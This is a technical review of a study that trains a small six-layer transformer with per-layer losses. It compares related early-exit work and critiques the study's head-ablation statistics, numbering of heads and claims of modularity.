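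Kerce's prediction also has some support, because at a margin of 2 the remaining error is only 0.12, while a word the model still gets wrong has an error above 0.5. Later layers can gain more by working on unsolved words than by repeating solved ones, and layer losses may help by getting the easy words solved early. However, the final loss also rewards work on unsolved words, and with λ = 0.1 the added losses exert only mild pressure. Only an ablation of matched models can show which effect is larger, because that depends on the architecture, the data and the stage of training.

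The argument about separate learning signals does not apply to the last layer, layer 5, which has its own loss in both models. Any increase in the modularity of its heads would have to come from the input they receive from earlier layers. If those layers already predict the easy words, the heads in layer 5 may be left with a narrower set of functions, but they may also become less important.

### Concentration in one head without a label

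For a very simple model, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, proved in October 2026 that gradient descent puts each feature into a single head. The model has one layer with three heads, and its input has three places. It learns two tasks at once, in which U, V and W are random signs (+1 or −1):

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| A | (U, V, 0) | bV |
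| B | (U, 0, W) | aU + cW |

The tasks conflict over U, which is irrelevant in task A and matters in task B. Each head h has four trainable numbers for each feature j, one each for its query, key, value and output. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the softmax attention then reduces to a simple formula. The head multiplies the feature by

c_hj = o_hj v_hj tanh(q_hj k_hj)

and the model's prediction is w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, where w_j is the sum of c_hj over the three heads. The training loss is

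½(w_0 − a/2)² + ¼(w_1 − b)² + ¼(w_2 − c)² + a²/8

Its minimum is at w_0 = a/2, w_1 = b and w_2 = c. The value a/2 is a compromise between 0, which suits task A, and a, which suits task B. This loss also does not determine how a feature is divided among the heads.

Gradient descent nevertheless selects one head per feature if the initial weights are random and small enough. For small values, c_hj is roughly the product of four numbers, and the gradient for each number is proportional to the product of the other three. If one head's numbers all start at 0.1 and another's at 0.05, the first head gets a gradient eight times as large, so its lead grows. Once the first head has brought w_j to the target, the error disappears and the other heads stop learning that feature while their contributions are still tiny. Nguyen and colleagues proved that these contributions stay below a constant times α⁴,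 where α is the scale of the initial weights. In this model, then, the other heads don't become backups because the gradient fades after a feature is learned.

Each of the three heads is equally likely to carry each feature, independently of the other features, as expected from a loss that does not change when heads are swapped. One head can therefore carry several features. The three features end up in three different heads with a probability of only 2/9, and all in the same head with a probability of 1/9. Concentrating each feature in one head therefore makes the heads localized and necessary, but not selective.

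With probability 4/9, the head that carries U carries neither V nor W. In that case, removing the head improves task A and harms task B. For a = 2, the mean squared error on task A falls from 1 to 0 and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4, even though training had reached the best possible compromise.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured heads in three ordinary language models with about 3 billion parameters each. They used one set of examples to search for up to three heads whose zeroing improved a task, then tested the selection on other examples. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in arithmetic for SmolLM3, from 70.4% to 83.5%. They do not claim that the mechanism in the small model explains these gains. The theorem depends on features the researchers fixed in advance, weight matrices that keep those features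 apart, and noiseless training on all the data at every step.

None of these models had layer losses, so the theorem is another reason to compare a supervised model with a control. The theorem doesn't cover copies in different layers, because its model has only one layer.

### Early-exit training

Layer losses are much older than the attempt to obtain modular heads with them, and the earlier work used them to save computation. In 2016 and 2017, image-recognition researchers attached extra classifiers, each with its own loss, to intermediate layers so that a network could stop early on easy pictures. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) traces how the idea later spread to language tasks. In 2020, Elbayad and colleagues gave every decoder layer of a translation model its own output projection, and CALM (2022) addressed how to decide when such a model should stop.

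LayerSkip has the same aim, and its loss closely resembles Kerce's. All layers share one output projection, and the loss is a weighted sum of next-token losses at different depths, with larger weights for deeper layers. The model can then draft text with its first layers and check the draft with the rest. When the layer losses are active, they are weighted considerably more heavily than Kerce's. With the settings for the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the loss halfway up the model has about a fifth of the weight of the final loss, and the loss at the second-to-last layer has three quarters, compared with a twelfth at the corresponding layer in Kerce's model.

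Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying the losses at all layers in every training step slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy, so they applied only some of the losses at each step. For Llama 2 7B, they applied each layer's loss once every eight steps. After further training on 52 billion tokens, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) fell from 1,900 to 8.12 for predictions taken from layer 16, but only from 4.32 to 4.30 for those from the last layer.

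The final layer got worse at some tasks, more so in newer models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama 2 7B fell from 46.0% to 43.1% and Llama 3 8B from 66.5% to 60.5%. These comparisons are between the original models and versions with extra training, so the extra data may account for part of the difference. In a fairer test, Elhoushi and colleagues trained models from scratch on 26 billion tokens with and without their method. With the method, the early layers again predicted better, while the last layer did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others.

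Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (November 2026), in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*, compared Llama 3.2 1B with the version trained with LayerSkip. For each layer they trained a linear map from the residual stream to the model's own frozen output projection, much like the tuned lens, and tested it on mathematics, code and reasoning problems. The LayerSkip version predicted the next token more accurately at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points, but the original was as good or better at the final layer. The intermediate-layer advantage mostly extended to the tokens two and three positions ahead, though it was smaller there.

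The linear map can correct for a difference in format, so the gain suggests that early layers had come to hold more usable information about the next token, as well as expressing it in the form the output projection uses. This is consistent with layer losses moving computation to earlier layers. It is weak evidence about redundancy, because a model that computes the answer early may or may not compute it again later.

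Elhoushi and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, and Suleymanzade and colleagues read the residual stream as a whole, so neither study measured heads. An ablation of heads in the LayerSkip models would also be hard to interpret, because LayerSkip combines its losses with layer dropout. During training it skips layers at random, and later layers more often, which trains the model to work without some of its parts. This could hide any tendency of the layer losses to make individual heads more necessary.

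A loss at every layer does not always make intermediate layers readable. In *BitSkip*, Bhuvaneswaran and Liu (2025) trained a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters and weights restricted to −1, 0 and +1. Adding early-exit training worsened its last-layer perplexity from 229 to 252, and from 185 to 216 in a variant with an extra step to smooth activations. In that variant, perplexity at the second-to-last layer was still 12,418, despite the loss there. Bhuvaneswaran and Liu blame interference at the shared output projection, which received gradients from all 12 layers although only the last had a useful representation. They also blame layer skipping.

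Bhuvaneswaran and Liu weighted the loss most heavily at the earliest layers, unlike Kerce, and used a small dataset and heavily restricted model weights, so the failure need not carry over. Still, it shows that anyone who adds a loss at every layer should check that predictions at those layers have improved before attributing changes in the heads to the loss. Bhuvaneswaran and Liu did not measure heads either.

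### Different targets at different depths

A next-token loss at every layer sets the same target at every depth, whereas the method in Shapiro's study, published in August 2026, gives each depth its own. Shapiro modified Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer language model, so that its middle 12 layers could run several times in a row. The training problems listed who passes to whom, for example "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai", and the model had to work out who comes three steps after Ben. The loss required the model's state to encode Max after the first loop, Eve after the second and Kai after the third.

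This specifies the intermediate computation much more precisely than a next-token loss does. If every loop were supervised only on the final answer, the model could satisfy the loss by reaching "Kai" as early as possible, without representing Max or Eve in a readable form.

To test whether the stepwise method depended on the extra labels, Shapiro removed them for the last 1,000 training steps and applied the loss only to the final answers. On new problems of one to four steps, 625 of 640 intermediate states (97.7%) were still correct. When the model ran for more loops than a problem needed, 357 of 384 extra states (93.0%) contained the next person in the chain, and only one repeated the answer. The model had learned to apply the rule once per loop and kept doing so without the extra labels.

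The same test could be applied to per-layer supervision by switching off the layer losses late in training and repeating the ablations, to see whether any modularity survives. Shapiro's result does not guarantee that it would, because all loops share the same weights, so training taught the model one repeated operation, whereas modular heads require different functions in different places. Shapiro decoded the state after each loop and did not measure heads, so a few heads may carry out the step, or the work may be spread over all 12 layers.

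## A small transformer trained with and without per-layer supervision

Kerce tested per-layer supervision by training two small transformers that differ only in whether they received the layer losses. Kerce compared how the two models' predictions change from layer to layer, then ablated heads in both. Predictions settle earlier in the supervised model, but we can't infer much about its heads from that alone.

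### The two models

Both models have six layers with six heads each. The residual stream has 384 dimensions, each head has 64, and each feed-forward block has 1,536 hidden units. The models use GPT-2's tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. These sizes imply about 30 million parameters, nearly two thirds of them in the token embeddings.

Kerce trained both models on grade-school instructional text, in batches of 64 sequences of 512 tokens. Training used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0003, 1,000 warmup steps, cosine decay, a weight decay of 0.1 and gradient clipping at 1.0. Dropout was 0.1 in both models, so if dropout encourages backups, they could form in either. Kerce does not give the number of training tokens, the validation losses or the number of random seeds, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a training length and could not compare losses with the original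 models.

The architecture belongs to a family that Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, describe in more detail. It splits the residual stream into two vectors at each position. The token stream t starts as the token's embedding and stays frozen. The context stream c starts at zero and collects the output of every attention and feed-forward block:

c_(ℓ+1) = c_ℓ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

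The blocks read the sum of the two streams, x_ℓ = t + c_ℓ. Kerce freezes t so that the network can't overwrite a token's identity or store hidden, redundant copies of its computations in the token stream.

In Kerce's equations, however, the queries, keys, values and predictions all come from the sum x_ℓ. This sum is the embedding plus everything that earlier blocks have added, which is the residual stream of an ordinary transformer. A block can still cancel the embedding by adding its negative to c. Freezing t is therefore only a change of notation, unless some component reads t by itself. In Kerce and Fox's models, the values come from the token stream alone, so with a frozen stream a head can copy only information about the original tokens. If Kerce's code also works that way, freezing t does constrain the model. If the code follows the printed equations, both models are ordinary transformers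 with a gate added to each head.

The gate scales the head's output before the head adds it to the stream:

g = σ(qW + b)

head output = g ⊙ (weighted sum of values)

q is the head's query at the current position, W and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, so each of the 64 coordinates has its own gate value. If all 64 gate values are near 0, the head contributes almost nothing at that position, no matter where it attends.

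An ordinary head has no gate to turn it off. Its attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the head still attends somewhere, often to the first token. Kerce took the idea of gating from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which computed the gate from the normalized residual stream instead of the query. In that paper's comparison, gates reduced the average share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Gates also lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 in a model with 15 billion parameters. Kerce expects gates to encourage specialization as well, by letting heads act only where they are useful. That is plausible, but lower perplexity and less attention to the first token do not establish it.

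### What the control isolates

The control model, which Kerce calls C2, has the same architecture, data and hyperparameters as the supervised model but receives only the final loss. Both have gates and a frozen token stream, so neither feature can explain a difference between them by itself. The layer losses may still work only in combination with these features. Testing that would take four models, and Kerce trained two of them:

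| Architecture | Final loss only | Losses at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Missing | Missing |
| Frozen token stream and gates | Control | Supervised model |

Without the top row, it is unclear whether layer losses would have the same effect in a standard transformer, or whether the control already differs from a standard transformer in modularity. Kerce acknowledges that the results apply only to this architecture and that the control is more constrained than a standard model. In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) trained a standard transformer with the same width and number of layers and heads, but without layer losses. That model fills only one of the two gaps, and only approximately, because the training data differed.

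Chance could also explain differences between the two models, since control models trained from different random seeds would differ from each other too. Training several models of each kind would show whether the layer losses make a larger difference than the seed does.

Kerce also names scale and data as limits. Larger models may compensate for damage in more sophisticated ways, or layer losses may work better in them, and experiments on a six-layer model can't show which. Grade-school text is more uniform than web text, and Kerce and Fox expect this to make interpretable structure easier to learn.

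### Describing a prediction with 163 numbers

Before ablating anything, Kerce wanted to sort predictions by how the model made them instead of by which words they involved. For each predicted token, Kerce computed 163 features:

| Group | Number of features | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 17 | How the prediction changes from layer to layer |
| Stability | 2 | When the prediction settles, and the longest run of correct layers |
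| Peak gated attention | 72 | The strongest attention of each head to any earlier token |
| Entropy | 72 | How widely each head spreads its attention |

The trajectory features start from the prediction read out at each layer. If the top token at a layer matches the model's final prediction, the first feature for that layer is the token's probability, and otherwise it is 0. The second is the margin, which is this number minus the probability of the second-ranked token. Invented values for "The keys to the cabinet" show how this works:

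| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Second-ranked probability | Recorded probability | Recorded margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | is | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | is | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | are | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 3 | is | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 4 | are | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 5 | are | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Five more features measure any drop in the recorded probability from one layer to the next. The example has a drop of 0.40 at layer 3. If "are" is the second-ranked token there, its actual probability is still 0.40, so the feature reflects a different token ranking first rather than a loss of confidence in "are".

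The stability depth is the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same as the final prediction. In the example it is 4, because "are" is the top token at layer 2 but does not remain so. The other stability feature is the longest unbroken run of layers that predict the true next token. If that token is "are", the run has length 2.

For the attention features, Kerce multiplied each attention weight by the average of the head's 64 gate values. The head in the earlier example gave "keys" a weight of 0.56, so with an average gate of 0.5, its gated attention to "keys" is 0.28. The peak feature keeps only the largest of these values and discards its position, so a head attending to a subject two words back looks the same as one attending to a subject ten words back.

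Averaging the gate can make a head look suppressed when it passes on part of its output. If the gate is fully open for 6 of the 64 coordinates and closed for the rest, the average is 0.09. Kerce treats heads with peaks below 0.1 as suppressed and sets their entropy to 0, even though this head might transmit something important in those six coordinates.

Entropy is low when a head concentrates on one token and high when it spreads its attention evenly. Kerce rescaled the weights on earlier tokens to add up to 1 before computing

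entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For the head above, the four earlier tokens have rescaled weights of about 0.10, 0.71, 0.10 and 0.10, which give an entropy of 0.92. Equal weights would give 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. The maximum grows with the number of earlier tokens and reaches 6.2 for 500, so this feature still depends somewhat on the prediction's position in the text.

### From features to clusters

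Kerce computed the features for 10,000 predictions from each model on the same text and sorted them into ten clusters with k-means. K-means places ten centers among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. It returns ten clusters whether or not the data fall into ten natural groups.

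To interpret the clusters, Kerce read 15 varied examples from each. In the supervised model, one cluster contained section headers and the openings of tutorials, which settled early. Another contained pronouns and the words they refer to, which settled late and came with strong attention from heads that seemed to track entities. A third contained conjunctions and relative pronouns, and a fourth contained ambiguous continuations in which the model had little confidence. The control's clusters looked more alike, but Kerce judged this by reading the examples and average profiles, without a score for how distinct the clusters are.

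The way the features store attention favors clusters that differ in depth. The peaks at the stability depth have 36 entries, one for each head in the model, but only the six heads of that layer get a value and the other 30 entries stay at 0. The positions of the filled entries therefore reveal the depth. Two predictions that each have six peaks of 0.6 do not differ in these entries if they settle at the same layer, but they are 2.08 apart if they settle at different layers, whether those are layers 1 and 2 or layers 1 and 5. This partly undoes Kerce's choice to store the stability depth as a single number, which was meant to place layer 1 closer to layer 2 than to layer 5.

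The same storage complicates a second analysis, in which Kerce kept the five largest attention values per head instead of one. Kerce compressed the resulting 455 features to 30 dimensions, which retained 73.9% of the variance, and clustered the tokens with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and may leave points unassigned. It found 555 clusters among 50,453 tokens and left 54% of the tokens unassigned. Most of the clusters contained predictions with a single stability depth. Kerce interprets this as a clean separation by depth, but the features already made that result likely.

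### When predictions settle

The clearest difference between the two models is in the stability depth itself:

| Stability depth | Supervised model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–1 | 26% | 5% |
| Layers 2–4 | 48% | 53% |
| Layers 5–6 | 26% | 42% |

Depth 6 is puzzling because the layers run from 0 to 5 and the last layer's prediction always matches the final prediction. The count may start at the token embeddings, or the code may compare each layer's prediction with the true next token. In the second case, depth 6 means that the model's final prediction was wrong, and the table mixes timing with accuracy.

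In Kerce's interpretation, the control's predictions settle in later layers and its work is spread redundantly over the layers, which makes self-repair possible. The figures do not show this. The layer losses directly train the readout that Kerce used to measure depth, so the supervised model's predictions should settle earlier even if none of its heads were modular.

A comparison of models without separate layers shows how large this effect can be. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) examines looped language models, which run the same block several times, trained either with a loss after the last loop only or with a loss after every loop:

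| Model size | Loss | Perplexity after 1 loop | Perplexity after 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | Last loop | 1.1 billion | 5.04 |
| 44 million | Every loop | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| 129 million | Last loop | 250 | 4.66 |
| 129 million | Every loop | 4.98 | 4.97 |

Without a loss after the first loop, predictions read out at that point were useless, even though the state contained enough information for three more loops to produce good ones. With a loss after every loop, the first prediction was about as good as the last. Predictions that settle early can therefore also mean that the rest of the network has little left to improve.

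Ordinary models do make some predictions early, when the measurement allows for a format different from the final layer's. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens, which corrects for such differences, on Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, both 32-layer models. When the predicted word was a determiner such as "the", it first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. The control's 5% may be too low, because an uncorrected readout misses predictions encoded in another format. However, *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) warns that a tuned lens may find predictions that the model has not really made, and that intermediate predictions still lack a clear definition.

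Some early predictions are also just good guesses. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, and later layers revised about 80% of those. When the frequent token happens to be right, the prediction counts as settled from the start. Kerce's examples of depth 0 include a comma after "continued" and "find" after "to", which a model can often guess from the current word without attention.

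A prediction can have a late stability depth even if it first appeared early. Elhoushi and colleagues show a case in which Llama 7B predicted the right answer, "range", at layer 7, in the first quarter of the network. The prediction's stability depth is late because it changed to something else between layers 22 and 26 before returning to "range".

Part of the shift in Kerce's supervised model may still be real, as it seems to have been in the LayerSkip model that Suleymanzade and colleagues tested with fitted linear maps. Fitting such maps to Kerce's two models would show how much of the gap between 26% and 5% comes from the format, but not which layers compute the prediction. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) notes this limit for both fixed and learned readouts.

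An intervention can measure when a model gathers information from the context without relying on a readout at intermediate layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. They then changed one relation in the story and ran the model again, replacing the last position's vector at a chosen layer with the one from the original story. If this restored the original answer, the last position already contained what it needed from the changed word by that layer. The same test would compare this timing across Kerce's models, whether or not their early layers are readable.

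### Comparing the clusters with raw activations

Kerce also checked that the feature clusters do not just group words of the same type. Clustering the activations at layer 5 directly gave five groups dominated by punctuation, function words, verbs, nouns and adjectives. Kerce compared these groups with the feature clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together. If one clustering puts a share p of all pairs together, the other a share q, and both put the same share s together, then

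index = (s − pq) / ((p + q)/2 − pq)

The index is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for random ones, because pq is the overlap expected by chance. Kerce obtained 0.008. If the ten feature clusters were equal in size, and the five activation clusters were too, p would be about 0.10 and q about 0.20. In that case, 2.00% of pairs would fall in the same cluster under both clusterings by chance, and an index of 0.008 corresponds to 2.10%.

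Kerce concludes that the features capture computational structure separate from vocabulary, and recommends the comparison as standard practice. The result supports the claim that the feature clusters are not just word types, but not the claim that they capture computational structure. Assigning the 10,000 predictions to ten groups at random, or by the last digit of their position in the text, would also give an index near 0.

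The comparison may also have been easy to pass. Kerce describes the raw activations as vectors of 768 numbers, twice the width of the model, possibly because they consist of the token stream and the context stream side by side. If so, half of each vector is the frozen embedding of the current token, and the vectors would almost certainly cluster by word type. The features instead describe the prediction of the next token and leave out the current token's identity by design.

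A low index is therefore only a first check. If the clusters reflect different ways of computing a prediction, ablating a given head should harm predictions in some clusters much more than in others, a difference that randomly assigned groups would not show.

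## Do ablations of the small transformer show modular heads?

Kerce reports no ablation results by cluster. The causal evidence comes instead from three small sets of test sentences. In each test, Kerce set the output of two heads in layer 5, the last layer, to zero and measured

Δ = P(correct answer after ablation) − P(correct answer before)

If Δ is negative, the heads were helping. If it is positive, the model does better without them.

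Kerce had sorted the heads of layer 5 by their attention patterns. Heads 4 and 5 are "entity heads", which follow mentions of people and things, and heads 2 and 3 are "anchor heads", which attend to syntactic landmarks. A third group, the "semantic heads", does not appear in the results. In the capitalization task, the model must produce a word in the form established by the context, such as a name that began with a capital letter earlier. In the gender task, it must identify which person a pronoun refers to when the context makes their genders clear. Winograd schemas also contain an ambiguous pronoun, but resolving it takes knowledge of the world. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy.

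Kerce's main results, with Δ in percent, are:

| Task | Cases | Heads ablated | Supervised model | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

Kerce concludes that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger, and that specific heads in the supervised model perform specific functions.

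### Capitalization

Kerce considers capitalization the clearest example and describes the result as an 11.4% loss of accuracy, with the model no longer able to copy a word's form from the context. But with eight test cases, accuracy can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the figure must refer to probabilities.

It also conflicts with another figure in the same paper. In a heat map of the ablation effects, zeroing the same two heads lowers capitalization by only 2.7% in the supervised model and 0.7% in the control, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 5.4. A misprint in one cell is unlikely, because the color scale runs only from about −4 to +4 and so doesn't include −11.4.

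Kerce does not explain the mismatch. The table might give relative changes, since 2.7 points is 11.4% of a starting probability of 0.24, and 0.7 points is 2.1% of 0.33. But Kerce defines Δ as a simple difference. The gender results are also the same in the table and the heat map, so the table would have to mix relative changes with percentage points.

The size of the effect matters because there are only eight cases. A mean of −2.7 could come from one sentence losing 21.6 points and the rest not changing. Kerce gives no standard deviation for this task. If it were 6.32 points, as in the supervised model's Winograd results, the standard error would be 6.32/√8, or 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 5.3 points on either side of the mean. That interval would clearly exclude zero for an effect of −11.4 but would include it for −2.7.

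### Gender and the numbering of heads

Zeroing the anchor heads lowers the probability of the correct answer by 2.0 points in the supervised model and 0.3 in the control, which gives the ratio of 6.7. Zeroing the entity heads hardly changes the gender score in the supervised model (−0.2) but lowers it by 3.3 points in the control, the largest effect in the heat map.

The control therefore does have a pair of heads that matters for gender. It just has different numbers. The result depends on how one pairs up the heads:

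| Comparison | Supervised model | Control | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same head numbers (2 and 3) | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Strongest reported pair in each model | −2.0 (heads 2 and 3) | −3.3 (heads 4 and 5) | 0.6 |

The control is more sensitive by the second comparison. The same change reduces the Winograd ratio from 23 to about 4, because the control's anchor heads have an effect of +0.3 on that task and its entity heads +0.05. Picking the strongest pair after seeing the results exaggerates its effect somewhat, so the pairs should be chosen on one set of sentences and tested on another.

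Head numbers generally don't correspond between separately trained models, because swapping two heads within a layer leaves the loss unchanged. Six heads form 15 pairs, so if two heads handle gender in each of two independently initialized models, the chance that both pairs have the same numbers is 1 in 15. Kerce does not say whether the two models started from the same random weights. Even if they did, training with different losses could have made the same function develop in different heads.

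Observations of other models agree with this. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. These heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but their positions in the model were much less consistent.

Researchers can instead match heads by what they attend to. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models up to 50 times each, starting from different random weights. They gave the same prompts to two of these models and, for each head in one, found the head in the same layer of the other with the most similar attention weights, measured by cosine similarity. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity of these best matches was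 about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again in the final layers.

That is encouraging for a comparison of last-layer heads like Kerce's. If the control's heads 4 and 5 matched the supervised model's heads 2 and 3, the right comparison for gender would be −3.3 against −2.0. Heads with similar attention could still have different functions, though. Kerce gives one list of entity and anchor heads and does not say which model's attention patterns it is based on. If it is based on the supervised model's, the control's heads were chosen for roles they may not have had.

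### Separate heads for separate tasks

Besides the larger effects, Kerce sees a difference in how tasks are distributed over heads. In the supervised model, the entity heads drive capitalization and the anchor heads drive gender, with little crossover. In the control, the entity heads affect both. The heat map gives these values, in percent:

| Model and heads | Capitalization | Gender | Winograd |
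|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, entity | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Supervised, anchor | no value | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Control, entity | −0.7 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| Control, anchor | no value | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The heat map has no number for the effect of the anchor heads on capitalization in either model. Kerce writes that this effect is minimal in the supervised model, but half of the claimed separation between the two tasks depends on that missing number.

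The control's entity heads are also quite selective. On the selectivity score of Barez and colleagues, where 0.33 would mean no selectivity, they reach 3.3/4.0, or 0.83, for gender. The supervised model's entity heads reach 2.7/4.0, or 0.68, for capitalization. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, instead subtracts the largest damage to any other task from the damage to the target task. This gives 2.6 points for the control's pair and 2.5 for the supervised model's. These scores are rough because there are so few test sentences, but they don't show that the supervised model is modular and the control entangled.

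Even a selective effect would not establish what the heads do. Quirke found five heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B whose removal damaged clock-time arithmetic about four times as much as any other tested task. Restoring the leading head's normal output on the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this head carried the instruction to add, Quirke copied its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the copied activation came from another subtraction problem. The head evidently carried general context rather than a specific instruction. Kerce's entity heads might likewise matter for capitalization without copying the capital letter, and zeroing them can't test whether they copy it.

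### The Winograd ratio

The factor of 23 at the top of Kerce's range is the supervised model's mean effect on the Winograd sentences, 1.15 points, divided by the control's, 0.05. Both means are small and both are uncertain. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, so with 50 cases it is

supervised model: 6.32/√50 = 0.89

control: 0.63/√50 = 0.09

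The supervised model's mean is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the control's is 0.6. Kerce's 95% confidence intervals for both means include zero. The supervised model's interval, obtained by resampling the cases (bootstrapping), runs from −0.38 to 3.12, and the control's runs from −0.12 to 0.23.

A ratio with such a denominator means very little. It would be about 6 if the control's true mean were 0.20, which is still inside its interval, and −23 if the true mean were −0.05. The difference between the two means, 1.10 points, is more stable. For two models tested on the same sentences, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, explain that one should subtract the results case by case and compute the standard error of the differences. Kerce does not report the individual results, but the standard deviation of the differences can't be smaller than 6.32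 − 0.63 = 5.69. Even with that minimum, the 95% interval would run from about −0.5 to 2.7, so the data do not establish a difference in the means.

These intervals may also be too narrow. In simulations of tests with right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues found that both the usual formula and the bootstrap understate uncertainty when there are few questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Kerce measures changes in probability instead, but the same problem could arise with only 50, 16 and 8 cases.

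Kerce interprets the positive mean as a sign that the entity heads interfere with reasoning, perhaps by simply tracking entities where the sentence requires something deeper. But the mean is not distinguishable from zero, so the data don't establish interference on average.

### What the wide spread could mean

Kerce rightly puts more weight on the spread of the effects than on their mean. If two heads help on some sentences and hurt on others, the effects cancel in the mean but still increase the standard deviation. The supervised model's standard deviation is ten times the control's, a difference far too large to come from the choice of 50 sentences. According to Kerce, the supervised model's wide spread shows which predictions depend on the entity heads, while the control's other components compensate for the ablated heads and keep every effect near zero.

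A model's starting probabilities also affect the spread. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Suppose the heads contribute 0.5 to the correct answer's logit in both models. If the supervised model gives this answer a probability of 0.50, ablation lowers it to 0.38, a loss of 12 percentage points. If the control gives it a probability of 0.02, ablation lowers it to 0.012, a loss of less than 1 point. The measured effects differ by a factor of about 16, even though the heads contribute equally to the logit in both models.

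A small change in an answer's logit changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and a tenth of that at p = 0.026. More confident predictions could therefore produce the whole tenfold difference in spread if the control gave most correct answers very low probabilities. Two models with the same architecture and data probably don't differ that much across 50 sentences, but Kerce doesn't report the starting probabilities needed to rule this out. Measuring the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, would largely remove the problem. In an experiment with GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio between two effects of 4.33 when measured in probabilities and 1.22 in logit differences.

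The supervised model could also be more fragile, so that removing any two heads would disturb it more. A disturbance unrelated to the question would raise the correct answer's probability about as often as it lowered it, so the effects would spread widely around a mean near zero, as they do on the Winograd sentences. Removing heads that supply information needed for the answer should mostly lower that probability. Kerce acknowledges a related trade-off, that the control's redundancy may make it more robust.

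If the heads habitually track entities, as Kerce proposes, we should be able to predict which sentences will suffer from their removal and which will benefit. Simple fragility does not imply this, and Kerce does not report such a test. The results for individual sentences would also show whether a few of them dominate. The plot of these results extends to +30 points, and one sentence at that value would account for 0.6 of the mean of 1.15 and for over 40% of the variance.

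### The steering curve

Kerce also varied the strength of the entity heads from 0 to 1.5 times normal and measured a "capitalization ratio", which the paper does not define. The ratio rose with head strength in both models, and its range was 4.3 times as large in the supervised model. Kerce takes the smoothness of this rise as evidence that one can adjust a behavior gradually, without retraining and without destroying other abilities.

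Smoothness is to be expected from almost any head in the last layer. If s is the scale applied to a head's output and c is the head's normal contribution to the margin between the capitalized and the lowercase form, then

margin = (contribution of everything else) + s·c

as long as the final normalization and the feed-forward block do not respond much. Rushing and Nanda use the same approximation, in which a logit is a sum of the direct effects of all components. With c = 1 and a contribution of 1 from everything else, the probability of the capitalized form is 0.73 at s = 0, 0.82 at 0.5, 0.88 at 1 and 0.92 at 1.5. A head with c = 0.25 and 1.75 from everything else produces an equally smooth curve, from 0.85 to 0.89. The shape of the curve reveals nothing about modularity. The difference in range shows that the heads have more influence on this task, but at s = 0 the scaling is the same as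 the zero ablation, so the curve largely repeats that result.

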